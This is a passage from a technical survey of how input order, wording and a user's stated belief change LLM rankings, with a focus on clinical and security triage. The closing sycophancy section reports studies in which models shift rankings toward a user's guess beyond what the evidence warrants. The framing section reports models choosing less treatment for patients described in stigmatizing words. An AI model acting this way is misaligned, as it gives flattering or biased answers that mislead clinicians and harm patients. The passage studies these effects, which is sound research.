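Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, call the first approach *permutation self-consistency*. They shuffle the list, have the model rank it, repeat this 20 times and return the ranking closest to all 20 results. Their measure of closeness is the *Kendall tau distance* $d$, the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. If $\hat\sigma_1, \dots, \hat\sigma_m$ are the rankings from $m$ shuffles, the combined ranking is

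$$\bar{\sigma} = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{m} d(\hat{\sigma}_i, \sigma).$$

Suppose the correct order of four messages is A B C D, and three shuffles give B A C D, A C B D and A B D C. Each result swaps one neighbouring pair. The table shows the total distance for the correct order and for each of the three results.

| Possible ranking | Distance to B A C D | Distance to A C B D | Distance to A B D C | Total |
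|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B A C D | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A C B D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| A B D C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The other 20 possible orders all have totals of 5 or more, so the method returns A B C D, which none of the runs produced. The method works here because the errors fall on different pairs. If the model had put D above C in every run, the combined ranking would have too. Tang and colleagues prove that their method converges on the true ranking as the number of runs grows, but the proof assumes that the model's errors are random. Preference cycles are another weakness. If three runs give A B C, B C A and C A B, these orders tie for the lowest total, 4, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

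With 20 passages in one prompt, 20 runs raised GPT-4's nDCG@10 from 0.609 to 0.649 on the 2019 TREC Deep Learning questions. Across all tasks, five runs gave about two thirds as much improvement as 20. The runs can happen in parallel, so 20 took at most a quarter longer than one.

To rank 100 passages, Tang and colleagues used RankGPT's sliding window and shuffled each window 20 times, which takes about 180 calls. This raised the score only from 0.750 to 0.757. Shuffling inside a window doesn't change which passages enter it, so the ranking still depends on the search order. When the team reversed that order, GPT-4 scored 0.678 without shuffling and 0.696 with it. With 20 passages in a single prompt, the combined ranking scored about the same from either starting order (0.649 and 0.656).

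### Asking about each pair in both orders

A pairwise prompt has only two orders. Qin and colleagues try both and count conflicting answers as a tie, which discards how strongly the model preferred each item. *LLM-RankFusion* (Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues, 2026) keeps that information by averaging log-odds across the two orders. An answer with probability $p$ has log-odds of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so 0 means an even choice.

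Let $u$ be the model's underlying preference for item $i$ over item $j$, and $b$ a constant bonus for whichever item comes first. The log-odds of choosing the first item are then

$$\delta_{ij} = u + b \quad \text{(item } i \text{ first)}, \qquad \delta_{ji} = -u + b \quad \text{(item } j \text{ first)},$$

and half the difference removes the bonus:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_{ij} - \delta_{ji}) = u.$$

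With $u = 0.4$ and $b = 1$, the model gives $i$ a probability of 0.80 when $i$ comes first and $j$ a probability of 0.65 when $j$ comes first. The answers conflict, so the older rule records a tie. Averaging the log-odds recovers 0.4, which is a probability of 0.60 for $i$. An earlier version of the paper, *LLM-RankFusion* (2024), averaged the probabilities instead. That method picks the same winner but gives a probability closer to 0.5, which is 0.58 here and 0.52 with $b = 3$. The difference matters if the software adds up probabilities over many comparisons.

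The bonus for coming first cancels only if it is the same in both orders of a pair, though it can vary between pairs. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality. This does not prevent the bonus from cancelling, because the answers are equally close in either order. The method fails if, for example, a long and alarming record gains more from coming first than a short one does. The two bonuses $b_i$ and $b_j$ then differ, and the result is off by $(b_i - b_j)/2$.

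Asking about each pair again in reverse order helps some models more than others. *LCES* (2025) scores essays by comparing them in pairs. On one set of essays, Mistral-7B changed its answer in 51% of pairs when the order was reversed. Correcting for this raised its agreement with the reference scores from 0.510 to 0.536, where 1 is perfect. For GPT-4o on another set, the correction raised agreement only from 0.649 to 0.653.

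When a model compares two items in both orders, the stage at which its answers are combined can make a large difference to accuracy. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), a model judged which of two responses was better. Combining the verdicts from the two orders gave 56.7% accuracy, while combining the probabilities and then taking a verdict gave 73.1% with the same number of calls. The mean squared error rose slightly, from 0.240 to 0.265, so part of the gain probably comes from replacing ties with a definite choice.

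Some variants change the number of prompts. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) uses four per pair, swapping the labels "1" and "2" as well as the texts. *LLM Optimization Unlocks Real-Time Pairwise Reranking* (2025) uses only one and always starts with the passage that the search ranked lower, which is meant to partly offset position bias. This could help with a model that favours the first position, but it would reinforce the search order with a model that favours the second, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when comparing summaries.

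Adding a worked example to the prompt has a less predictable effect. Zeng and colleagues showed each model one pair in both orders, with the same passage winning both times. This nearly removed the bias of Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, which had favoured the second passage. But it made GPT-4, which had been almost neutral, strongly favour the first.

None of these methods removes preference cycles, and when there are cycles, the sorting algorithm can make the result depend on the input order again. Zeng and colleagues reversed the order of the search results and sorted the passages with bubble sort, which compares neighbours. A relevant passage at the bottom then has to win many comparisons in a row, and one wrong comparison can stop it. GPT-4's nDCG@10 fell from 0.720 to 0.677, and Mixtral-8x7B's from 0.651 to 0.399. With heapsort, which arranges the items in a tree so that each needs only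 a few wins to reach the top, the scores fell by only 0.005 and 0.031 respectively. The paper proposes combining rankings from several sorting algorithms or several models.

### Order-invariant models

In *One Pass, Any Order*, Bito and colleagues propose InvariRank, which removes the influence of input order from both attention and position encoding. A candidate's tokens can attend only to one another and to the shared context, which holds the instructions and the user's history. Position numbers restart for every candidate, so if the shared context is 500 tokens long, each candidate begins at position 501. Each candidate's score is the average log-probability of its tokens, and one model call scores the whole list.

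Bito and colleagues tested InvariRank on lists of 25 films or books. For Llama-3.2-3B on films, Kendall's tau between rankings of different shuffles was 0.99, compared with 0.89 after ordinary fine-tuning, but nDCG@10 was lower, at 0.817 compared with 0.849. The largest drop in nDCG@10 was for Mistral-7B on books, from 0.462 to 0.417. Blocking attention accounted for most of the consistency, giving a tau of 0.92 on its own, compared with 0.54 for shared positions alone.

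An InvariRank score depends only on the item and the shared context, so the method is pointwise ranking with all the items in one call, and the model can no longer compare them. In tests by Frohmann and colleagues, a scorer chose better among answers to maths problems when it read them in groups of four than when it read each alone (0.807 against 0.711 on nDCG@1, which counts only the top item). But on RM-Bench, a set of deliberately difficult comparisons, reading answers together lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.715. For questions whose answers are spread over several passages, the benefit of a shared prompt disappeared when the team replaced the other passages with unrelated text of the same length, so the benefit came from the content of those passages. In triage, a model that isolates records could not connect five minor alerts from the same computer.

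*RoToR* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) keeps attention between the items. It first sorts them by a rule that ignores the input order, such as alphabetical order. The model then processes each item as though it came last, so each can draw on all the others. If the sorted order is A B C D, the model processes item B as though the order were C D A B, and item C as though it were D A B C. For the question that follows the list, the model always uses the order A B C D.

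The team tested RoToR on question answering, not ranking, with open models from 2024. When one of 30 passages held the answer, an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B answered between 51.5% and 55.6% of questions correctly, depending on where that passage stood. RoToR scored between 59.0% and 59.5%, while a method that isolated the passages scored 14%. However, unmodified Qwen1.5-7B scored 73% when the answer came first, and no more than 63% with RoToR. RoToR can also require much more computation. For Llama-3.1-8B with 30 passages, it added 15 times the computation of the unmodified model, which is more than ten ordinary runs on shuffled lists would have needed.

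A fixed order also isn't neutral. With 30 passages, reversing RoToR's alphabetical order lowered accuracy by one to two points. If the model favours certain positions, an alphabetical rule makes a record's advantage depend on its first words. A shuffle test would not detect this, yet changing "chest pain" to "pain in chest" could move the record to a different position. The same problem arises when a developer sorts every list before sending it to the model.

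Changing the attention of an existing model can also make its rankings worse. Frohmann and colleagues applied PINE, an earlier method that reorders the items inside the attention computation, to Qwen3-4B. On the 2019 web-search questions, nDCG@10 fell by 0.122 and order sensitivity rose. Users of closed models can't change the attention, so they have to rely on repeated calls.

### Equal ranking quality, different decisions

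*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* compares several remedies by their effect on final decisions. It uses 18 collections: five of web-search questions, eleven from the BEIR suite and two of legal documents from a commercial search provider. For each query, the scorers graded 100 candidates in batches of 20, under ten random orders. Frohmann and colleagues chose a score threshold for each collection on half of the queries, then applied it to the other half.

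They repeated the comparison on two other tasks. In one, a second model answered questions using the five highest-scoring of ten passages. In the other, the software picked the best and worst of four to eight written responses, as it would to prepare training data for another model.

The five trained scorers all started from Qwen3-4B and, for reranking, learned from about 30,000 queries that the same model had graded. The first learned from one order per list. The second learned from grades averaged over ten orders. Two others saw shuffled copies of each list, one of them with DebiasFirst's reweighting of errors. The fifth used the team's own method, order-consistency fine-tuning (OC-SFT), which scores each list in two orders and minimises

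$$L = \operatorname{mean}_d \big(s_1(d) - y(d)\big)^2 + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2} \operatorname{mean}_d \big(s_i(d) - \bar{s}(d)\big)^2.$$

Here $s_i(d)$ is the score of document $d$ in order $i$, $\bar{s}(d)$ is the average of its two scores, and $y(d)$ is its target grade. The first term keeps the scores close to the targets, and the second penalises any difference between a document's scores in the two orders. For reranking, the weight $\lambda$ was 5.

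| Scorer | nDCG@10, reranking | Overlap of kept sets | Answers that change | Best-and-worst pairs that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.370 | 0.44 | 22% | 88% |
| Same, with calibrated scores | 0.372 | 0.43 | 22% | 87% |
| Same, average of ten orders | 0.465 | 0.71 | 16% | 64% |
| Jina-reranker-v3 | 0.447 | 0.67 | 17% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.468 | 0.71 | 9% | 49% |
| Trained on one order | 0.449 | 0.66 | 18% | 87% |
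| Trained on averaged grades | 0.455 | 0.74 | 15% | 72% |
| Trained on shuffled copies | 0.455 | 0.76 | 16% | 71% |
| Same, with DebiasFirst reweighting | 0.454 | 0.76 | 16% | 72% |
| OC-SFT | 0.459 | 0.84 | 13% | 66% |

The five trained scorers are almost equal on nDCG@10 but keep very different shares of the same documents. A threshold applies to the scores, so a small change in a score near the threshold can add or drop a document. Among seven systems with similar ranking quality, the one with the best nDCG@10 was different from the one with the most stable set of kept documents on 11 of the 18 collections.

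Even at an overlap of 0.84, about one kept document in ten changes between two orders. Of the documents kept in only one order, 22% were relevant, compared with 44% of those kept in both. A triage system with the same figures would still drop real cases because of their place in the list.

The sets kept by a single OC-SFT run were more stable than those kept by averaging ten runs of the untrained model, at a tenth of the cost per query, although the ten runs did slightly better on the written responses. Combining the two remedies by averaging ten OC-SFT runs raised the overlap to 0.95. OC-SFT was more stable than training on averaged grades for all 12 open models in the study, which had 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The study included only one recent closed model, GPT-5.4, and no models that reason before scoring.

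For simple relevance, scoring items separately may be enough. A version of Qwen3-4B trained to grade one passage at a time has no input order to depend on, and its score of 0.466 is statistically indistinguishable from that of OC-SFT. It is slower, however, since batches of 20 cut the time per query by 45%.

GPT-5.4 produces so many ties that its results depend heavily on how they are broken. The table uses a rule that ignores the input order, and with it GPT-5.4 changed 49% of best-and-worst pairs, compared with 66% for OC-SFT. With the common rule of keeping tied items in their input order, GPT-5.4 changed 85%, more than OC-SFT.

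A fixed rule for breaking ties can also make a model look more stable than it is. If the software always orders tied documents by ID, they come out in the same order every time, which raises the model's stability score. On the paper's index of order sensitivity, GPT-5.4 would rank second among the reranking systems, but only about sixth after discounting tied pairs. The team therefore left out GPT-5.4's figure. A stability figure is hard to interpret without knowing the share of ties and the rule for breaking them.

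### Stable but wrong

A scorer that gives every item zero and breaks ties by record number produces the same ranking whatever order the items are presented in, but that ranking is useless for triage. Frohmann and colleagues report that training a model only to avoid disagreement between orders produces a similar scorer, one that is "consistent but relevance-free", so their method also needs the target grades.

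A more realistic danger is a model that makes the same mistake in every order. Let $t$ be an item's true urgency, $\mu$ its average score over all orders, and $\sigma^2$ the variance that comes from the order. The expected squared error after averaging $K$ independent shuffles is

$$(\mu - t)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}.$$

Averaging over more orders reduces only the errors that order causes. In Frohmann and colleagues' tests with written responses, averaging ten orders raised the untrained model's accuracy in picking the best response from 59% to 71% on RewardBench-2, where order caused many of the errors. On RM-Bench, accuracy barely changed (70.9% to 71.1%), so nearly all the errors remained. Greater stability also doesn't guarantee a better ranking for each query. OC-SFT was much more stable than the scorer trained on one order, but it produced worse rankings for 28% of the 2019 web-search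 queries.

Averaging scores across orders can make a miss more likely. Suppose staff see only messages that score above 2, and a critical message deserves a 3, but the model gives it 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between orders. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a single run puts the message above the cut-off about 16% of the time. The average of ten runs is more stable, with a standard deviation of only 0.32, so it exceeds the cut-off less than 0.1% of the time.

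The same ten runs could help if staff looked at them separately. About 82% of the time, at least one run would put the message above the cut-off. Staff would therefore catch most such messages if they opened everything that crossed the cut-off in any run, but they would also have to open harmless messages that crossed it by chance.

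## Framing: how the wording of a record changes its rank

*Framing sensitivity* is a change in a record's rank when its wording changes but the facts that matter do not. For example, a model may rank the same patient differently depending on whether a nurse writes that the patient "reports" or "insists" they have chest pain. Averaging over input orders cannot correct this error because it comes from the record's wording. A counterfactual test for framing rewrites a single record, but it is hard to do this without changing the facts, and most of the experiments on patient records changed some of them.

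### Three kinds of wording change

A tester can change a record's text in three ways:

- *Rewording* states the same facts in other words, as with "reports" and "insists".
- An *irrelevant detail* is an added fact that should not count, such as the patient's type of insurance.
- A *possibly relevant detail* is an added fact that may count, such as a discharge from hospital last week.

Two versions state the same facts if a reader could infer each from the other. A detail $d$ is irrelevant if it does not change the probability of the outcome $y$ for a reader who already knows the rest of the record $r$:

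$$P(y \mid r, d) = P(y \mid r)$$

A change to a record is pure framing only if it rewords the record and leaves the facts the same. A model that reacts to an irrelevant detail is also wrong, but someone first has to show that the detail is irrelevant, which usually takes data on real patients' outcomes. If the detail may be relevant, a change in rank could be correct, and the tester has to check whether its direction and size are right.

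### Details that push patients down the queue

Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas published a large test of added details in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026. They used emergency records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center to pair patients who had looked about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), three open models had to predict which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and which should have priority. The article does not name the models, and describes their accuracy before the team added any details only as "well above chance".

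The team then added a detail to the summary of the patient who later deteriorated, and counted how often the model switched its choice to the other patient. It made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. The table gives the results reported by Alexander (2026) in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*.

| Change to the record | Effect on the patient who later deteriorated |
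|---|---|
| Frequent emergency visits | Lost priority in up to 9.4% of comparisons, with some harm in every model and dataset |
| History of psychiatric emergencies | Lost priority in up to 9.5% |
| Stigmatizing instead of neutral wording | Lost priority more often in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points |
| Race, language or insurance status | No consistent harmful shift |

The figures of 9.4% and 9.5% are the worst results, not averages, and they need a baseline. Because the team matched the patients on severity, many pairs must have been close calls, and almost any extra sentence might have changed the result for some of them. The comparison between two wordings is better evidence that wording matters because both versions add a sentence, provided that they state the same facts.

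### Stigma or information?

The two wordings in each pair do not convey the same facts, at least in the examples the university gives. One pair contrasts "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" with "17 visits in the past 12 months". The neutral version mentions illnesses that the other leaves out, and those illnesses are a reason to worry. The other pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The first patient is in treatment and the second injected heroin that day, so a doctor would examine them differently.

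Some of the effect could therefore be a response to the extra information, but the direction of the shift in the heroin example suggests otherwise. Injecting drugs raises the risk of an overdose and of infections of the blood and heart valves, so the extra facts should generally move the patient up. Since the stigmatizing wording did more harm in every case, it presumably moved this patient down. Recent drug use could be a less alarming explanation for some symptoms, such as drowsiness, though drowsiness after heroin can itself be an emergency.

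The case of the frequent visitor is less clear. Suppose a model gives a patient a 55% chance of being the one who deteriorates, and frequent visitors really deteriorate less often than similar patients, so that learning the patient is one multiplies the odds by 0.7. The odds fall from 1.22 to 0.86, a probability of 46%, and the model switches to the other patient. The switch would be a mistake in this case but still the best guess for patients with that description.

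The patients who lost priority were the ones who later got worse, so the model gave up a right answer. That matters to a hospital that wants to know how many such patients it would miss, but it doesn't show that the detail was uninformative. The team inserted the detail into the summaries, so the outcomes can't show whether real frequent visitors deteriorate less often. And because the detail always went to the patient who deteriorated, even a truly reassuring one, such as a normal heart tracing an hour earlier, could only have made the model less accurate.

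Records of real patients could show whether the shift is an error. If frequent visitors deteriorate as often as other patients with the same symptoms and vital signs, the detail should not lower anyone's rank, and the whole shift is an error. If they deteriorate less often, the shift is an error only if it is larger than the data justify. Also adding each detail to the other patient would show how often it improves the choice. Until both checks are done, the experiment supports a warning about harm more strongly than an estimate of stigma.

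### Thirty-two paired details

*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) covers a wider range of details but uses only OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A *proxy variable* is a fact that stands in for something else, as insurance may stand in for income. The model scored 220 emergency visits on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. It scored each visit first without any added sentence and then with each description from 32 pairs, such as living with family in a stable home or living alone in an assisted facility.

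For three quarters of the 32 pairs, the average score differed significantly between the two versions. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce one or two such results. Some details moved the score in the same direction in both versions, which Zhang takes as a sign that the model reacts to certain words without understanding them. Another possible explanation is that triage notes don't usually mention that a patient feels safe at home, so the remark may suggest that someone had a reason to ask.

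ChatGPT drafted the sentences, and Zhang removed clinically relevant information from them but missed some. One sentence places the patient at the hospital within ten minutes of the first symptoms, which matters greatly in a suspected stroke. Another describes a night worker with frequent fatigue, which is a symptom. Others mention a discharge within the past two weeks or fear of a violent partner. The prompt's instructions were to assign level 2 to high-risk situations and severe distress, so a model that moved the frightened patient up may have been following them. Three quarters therefore overestimates the share of details that bias the model.

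A useful detail can also cause unfairness. The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity, but Zhang found that White patients in the hospital's data were more likely to arrive that way than equally ill Black patients.

### The same facts in doubting words

*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing pure framing in medicine. Clinical experts wrote a neutral case description for each of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences with stigmatizing ones, seven for each of three types. *Doubt* questions what the patient reports, *blame* attributes missed treatment to personal failings, and *maligning* uses insults or stereotypes. Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same.

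Even so, not all the published pairs pass the test of mutual inference. The table shortens some of them.

| Neutral version | Stigmatizing version | Do the facts change? |
|---|---|---|
| Still has 10/10 pain | Insists his pain is "still a 10" | No |
| Could not always take his diuretics because of difficulty getting to the pharmacy | Intermittently noncompliant because of "trouble" getting there | Hardly, though the quotation marks cast doubt on the reason |
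| Movement limited by discomfort | Poor effort in the movement test | Yes, the cause of the result changes |
| Sometimes needs more oxycodone than prescribed | Frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early | Yes, both the frequency and the early shortage |
| Has 8–10 pain crises a year that usually need opioids | Narcotic dependent and often in the emergency department | Yes, the crises disappear and dependence appears |

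The team tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude-4.6-Sonnet, Gemini-3.0-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 but no GPT-6 model, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Each model chose one of four treatments, scored 0 for the most cautious, 50 for the two intermediate ones and 100 for the most comprehensive. To avoid depending on a single description, the team made 128 versions of each case with different names, ages and other personal details, and shuffled the treatment options.

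All nine models tended to choose less intensive treatment after reading stigmatizing language. A single stigmatizing sentence significantly changed their choices, and the effect grew with the number of sentences. Doubt lowered the treatment scores most, followed by blame and maligning. Scores dropped most for fibromyalgia, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the lack of any laboratory test for it, since the model then has little evidence beyond what the patient reports. Qwen-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed their treatment choices most and GLM-5.0 least. The patient's personal details had far smaller effects than the stigmatizing language.

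The scores measure how much treatment a model chose, not whether the choice was right. For sickle cell pain, 4 mg of hydromorphone, a strong opioid, earns the full 100 points and 1 mg earns 50, though the higher dose is not necessarily better. The experiment also did not rank patients against each other. If every record had the same doubting tone, all the patients' scores might fall by about the same amount, leaving their order unchanged. In practice only some notes use such language, and those patients would fall behind the rest.

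The nurse who wrote "insists" saw the patient, unlike the model, so the nurse's doubt can be evidence. But the doubt may have come from an earlier note rather than an examination. Huang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which physicians who had read stigmatizing notes treated patients less aggressively. A sceptical phrase can therefore pass from one note to the next without anyone checking it, and a model that uses it as evidence counts the same suspicion again.

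Neutral rewording seems to have much less effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) presents short scenarios in which a model must choose whether to protect a living being or an object first. Gemini 3.8 Flash was instructed to reword 285 of them while keeping every physical fact, number and option, and 262 of the rewrites passed a check by two other models. Across four models, including the decision model Jev, the share of choices that put the living being first did not change reliably. Individual choices may still have flipped in both directions, and the rewrites contained no loaded language. Still, the result suggests that a model can be fairly robust to ordinary paraphrase and remain vulnerable to words that carry a judgement.

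### Cleaning the record first

Huang and colleagues tested two remedies on the most biased model for each medical condition. Having the model reason more before answering reduced the bias but did not remove it, and it helped less when the description contained many stigmatizing phrases. For cirrhosis, where the model was Gemini, the benefit nearly vanished when there were many such phrases. The second remedy had the model rewrite the case in neutral language and then choose a treatment from its rewrite. This worked less well than extra reasoning, and the team concludes that models struggle to identify stigmatizing language even while it influences them.

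That conclusion may apply only to models without special training. In *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models*, a version of Llama-3 8B trained for the task classified intensive-care notes with 97.2% accuracy, and notes from a different health system with 97.9%. Software could use such a detector to flag records for a person to check. Rewriting them is harder because some changes require information about what happened. Replacing "insists" with "reports" is safe, but replacing "poor effort" with "limited by discomfort" requires evidence that discomfort limited the patient.

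### Two questions, two orders

The instruction has wording too, and here a small change can alter what the model is supposed to rank. "Who is likelier to deteriorate?" asks for a prediction. "Who should be seen first?" asks for a decision, which also depends on how much good it would do to see each patient now. Suppose three patients are waiting:

| Patient | Chance of deteriorating after a wait | Chance if a doctor comes now | Reduction |
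|---|---|---|---|
| A, comfort care for advanced cancer | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| B, suspected blood infection | 30% | 15% | 15 points |
| C, severe allergic reaction | 20% | 1% | 19 points |

In this example, the correct answer to the first question is A, B, C. The correct answer to the second is C, B, A if the aim is to prevent as many deteriorations as possible. Neither order accounts for pain, and a patient with a dislocated shoulder may deserve to be seen early despite having almost no risk of deterioration.

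The Emergency Severity Index combines several of these considerations. In the version Zhang gave the model, the top two levels cover danger as well as severe pain and distress, while the lower three depend on how many resources, such as laboratory tests or scans, a stable patient will need. A stable patient who needs two tests therefore ranks above one who needs a single test, even if the second patient is more likely to deteriorate.

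The question also determines which details should count and how answers should be scored. Fear of a violent partner has little bearing on whether a sprained wrist will get worse, but it is a good reason to find the patient a private room quickly. Later deterioration is the right standard for judging a prediction but is less suitable for judging priority, because a model that chose the patient with more to gain from prompt care would be marked wrong whenever the other patient deteriorated. Jarrett and colleagues asked both questions, but UT Southwestern does not report how often the answers differed.

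### Rewording the instruction

In search, developers have varied the instruction far more than the documents. *An Investigation of Prompt Variations for Zero-shot LLM-based Rankers* (2024) tested 1,248 prompts on small open models and found that prompt wording sometimes mattered more than the choice between pointwise, pairwise and other ranking formats. If a comparison uses only one prompt per ranking method, the differences it finds may therefore come from the prompts rather than the methods.

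The largest effects come from prompts that assign the model a role. In *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B that it was, for example, an "expert" or a "hopeless" search assistant that ranks passages "carefully" or "wrongly". With negative descriptions, nDCG@10 on the 2019 web-search questions ranged from 0.094 to 0.555, depending on three words in the prompt. Scores varied less with positive descriptions. A low score after a prompt about ranking wrongly is weak evidence of a framing error, since the model may just be doing what the prompt describes. More surprisingly, some negative descriptions did as well as positive ones, or better, in pairwise ranking.

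Changing only the permitted answers helps isolate the effect of wording. *FreeRet* (2025) asked models that read both images and text whether an item matched a query. Accuracy was 5.0% lower when the models had to answer "Right" or "Wrong" rather than "True" or "False", although the question was logically the same. The paper suggests that other associations the models learned for these words in training affect their choice.

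Some rerankers work almost as well without an instruction. The method in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025), which estimates relevance from the attention inside Mistral 7B, averaged 50.9 out of 100 on the BEIR search tests with its usual instruction and 50.4 with none. But on Quora, a collection of questions where the usual instruction described the task poorly, a prompt written for that task raised the scores by a large margin. For such a system, the content of the instruction matters much more than its phrasing, which gives triage developers a reason to focus on defining urgency.

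Studies of models as graders seem to show much greater sensitivity to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, on five versions of each grading instruction. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Repeating one version gave a kappa of 0.89. Across versions, kappa fell to 0.24 in the paper's headline figure, or 0.40 on average in its breakdown by task. Human graders using the same versions reached 0.80. In some cases, changing the wording reversed the ranking of the AI models being graded.

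These figures are less alarming for ranking for two reasons. First, some versions of the instruction differ in meaning. One uses "understandable" where another uses "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a higher standard. Second, this kappa counts only identical grades as agreement. If one instruction produces grades of 3, 5 and 8 and another produces 4, 6 and 9, none of the grades match but the order is the same. The paper also presents the problem as universal across older and newer models, but its comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 measured how much the two models agreed with each other, not how much each model's grades changed with the wording.

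Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, measured grades and order separately. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded web passages from 0 to 3 under instructions that ranged from rude to deferential but contained identical grading rules. No tone changed a model's average nDCG@10 by more than 0.011 compared with a neutral tone. The order still changed. Kendall's tau between the rankings fell as low as 0.743, which means that about one pair in eight changed places in a ranking without ties.

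Tone mainly changed how strictly some models graded. DeepSeek V4 Flash was initially more lenient than the human assessors, and it became stricter when the prompt was either very rude or very polite, which brought its grades closer to theirs. One deferential wording reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement with the assessors from 0.45 to 0.27 on a similar kappa measure, while two equally polite wordings did not. How much a change in strictness matters depends on the cut-off. If staff always open the first 20 alerts, lowering every grade by the same amount does no harm. If software closes every alert below a fixed grade, the same change closes more alerts, and some of them may be real attacks.

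## Sycophancy: rankings that follow the user's hypothesis

A model's ranking can also depend on what the user says. Suppose a doctor writes, "I think this is a panic attack. Which of these notes matter most?" and the model moves the notes about anxiety above an abnormal heart tracing. *Sycophancy* in ranking means shifting the order toward the user's stated belief more than that belief justifies as evidence. A changed order alone doesn't show sycophancy, because the user may have asked for the change or know something the records leave out.

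### Requests and guesses

A user who asks for evidence that X is true wants supporting items first. In *ConQRet* (2024), a model writes arguments for one side of a controversial question. Supporting documents make the argument easier to write, so the reranker, GPT-4o-mini, received instructions written for that side and was supposed to put those documents first.

A user who asks which item matters most and adds a guess is still asking for the most important item, whether or not it supports the guess. The most useful item may even be one that could prove the guess wrong. For example, if an analyst is fairly sure that an alert is a false alarm, a login from an unknown country deserves attention before a tenth record of normal activity.

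The guess can still be evidence. Suppose exactly one of two alerts, A and B, is critical, and the user picks out the critical one 70% of the time. If the user names A, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{guess})}{P(B \mid \text{guess})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{0.7}{0.3},$$

so the guess multiplies the odds by 7/3. The table shows how far it should move a model that had judged A from the records alone.

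| Probability of A from the records | Probability after the guess | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | A first |
| 40% | 61% | A first, though B was ahead before |
| 30% | 50% | Tie |
| 20% | 37% | B still first |

A model that goes from 20% to 60% multiplies the odds by six instead of 7/3. The excess factor of about 2.6 is sycophancy, and here it puts the wrong alert first. A model that goes from 40% to 60% also reverses the order, but it raises the odds slightly less than it should.

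The factor of 7/3 holds only if the user's guess adds information that the records lack. A nurse who has seen the patient's grey skin adds some, but an analyst who has read only the same alerts as the model adds less, because the model has already counted much of the evidence behind the guess. The factor also depends on the length of the list. If a user can find the one critical alert among 20 in 70% of cases, and the errors fall evenly on the other 19, the guess multiplies the odds of the named alert against any other single alert by 0.7 ÷ (0.3/19), or about 44.

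### How far a stated belief moves a model

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, measured such movements in log-odds. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation would end, under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with the prediction of a named third person, and with the same prediction from the user. The sycophancy score is the extra shift when the user replaces the third person:

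$$\text{shift} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{user}}}{1-p_{\text{user}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{third}}}{1-p_{\text{third}}}$$

Attributing a belief to the user multiplied GPT-4o-mini's odds by about 1.5 compared with stating no opinion, but by only 1.08 compared with attributing the belief to a third person. The corresponding factors for Claude Haiku 4.5 were 1.16 and 1.07. For Llama-3.2-1B, both were about 3.2, so nearly all of its shift depended on who held the belief.

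A factor of 1.5 is correct for a user who is right 60% of the time. The prompts did not give the user's track record, so we cannot tell from the total shift whether GPT-4o-mini moved too far. The comparison with a third person helps, but it assumes that the user knows no more than a stranger, which is often untrue in a clinic. It also fails to detect a model that gives everyone's opinion too much weight.

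Newer models take a source's reliability into account. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions with suggested answers. The models adopted a wrong answer more often when the prompt gave its source a better track record. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's. Telling a model that a factual grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference, which suggests that models don't adopt suggested answers mainly to please the user.

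A model can also resist users' suggestions simply because it is reluctant to change its answer. On a mixture of right and wrong suggestions, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, against 78% for Sonnet 5. When a trustworthy source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. A test that counted only concessions to users would rate Opus 5 far better without showing how rarely it accepted a good correction.

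### Diagnoses, climate claims and code reviews

There seems to be no published experiment comparing a model's rankings of the same list with and without the user's hypothesis in the prompt. The evidence below comes from related tasks, so it shows that the risk is real but not how many places an item would drop.

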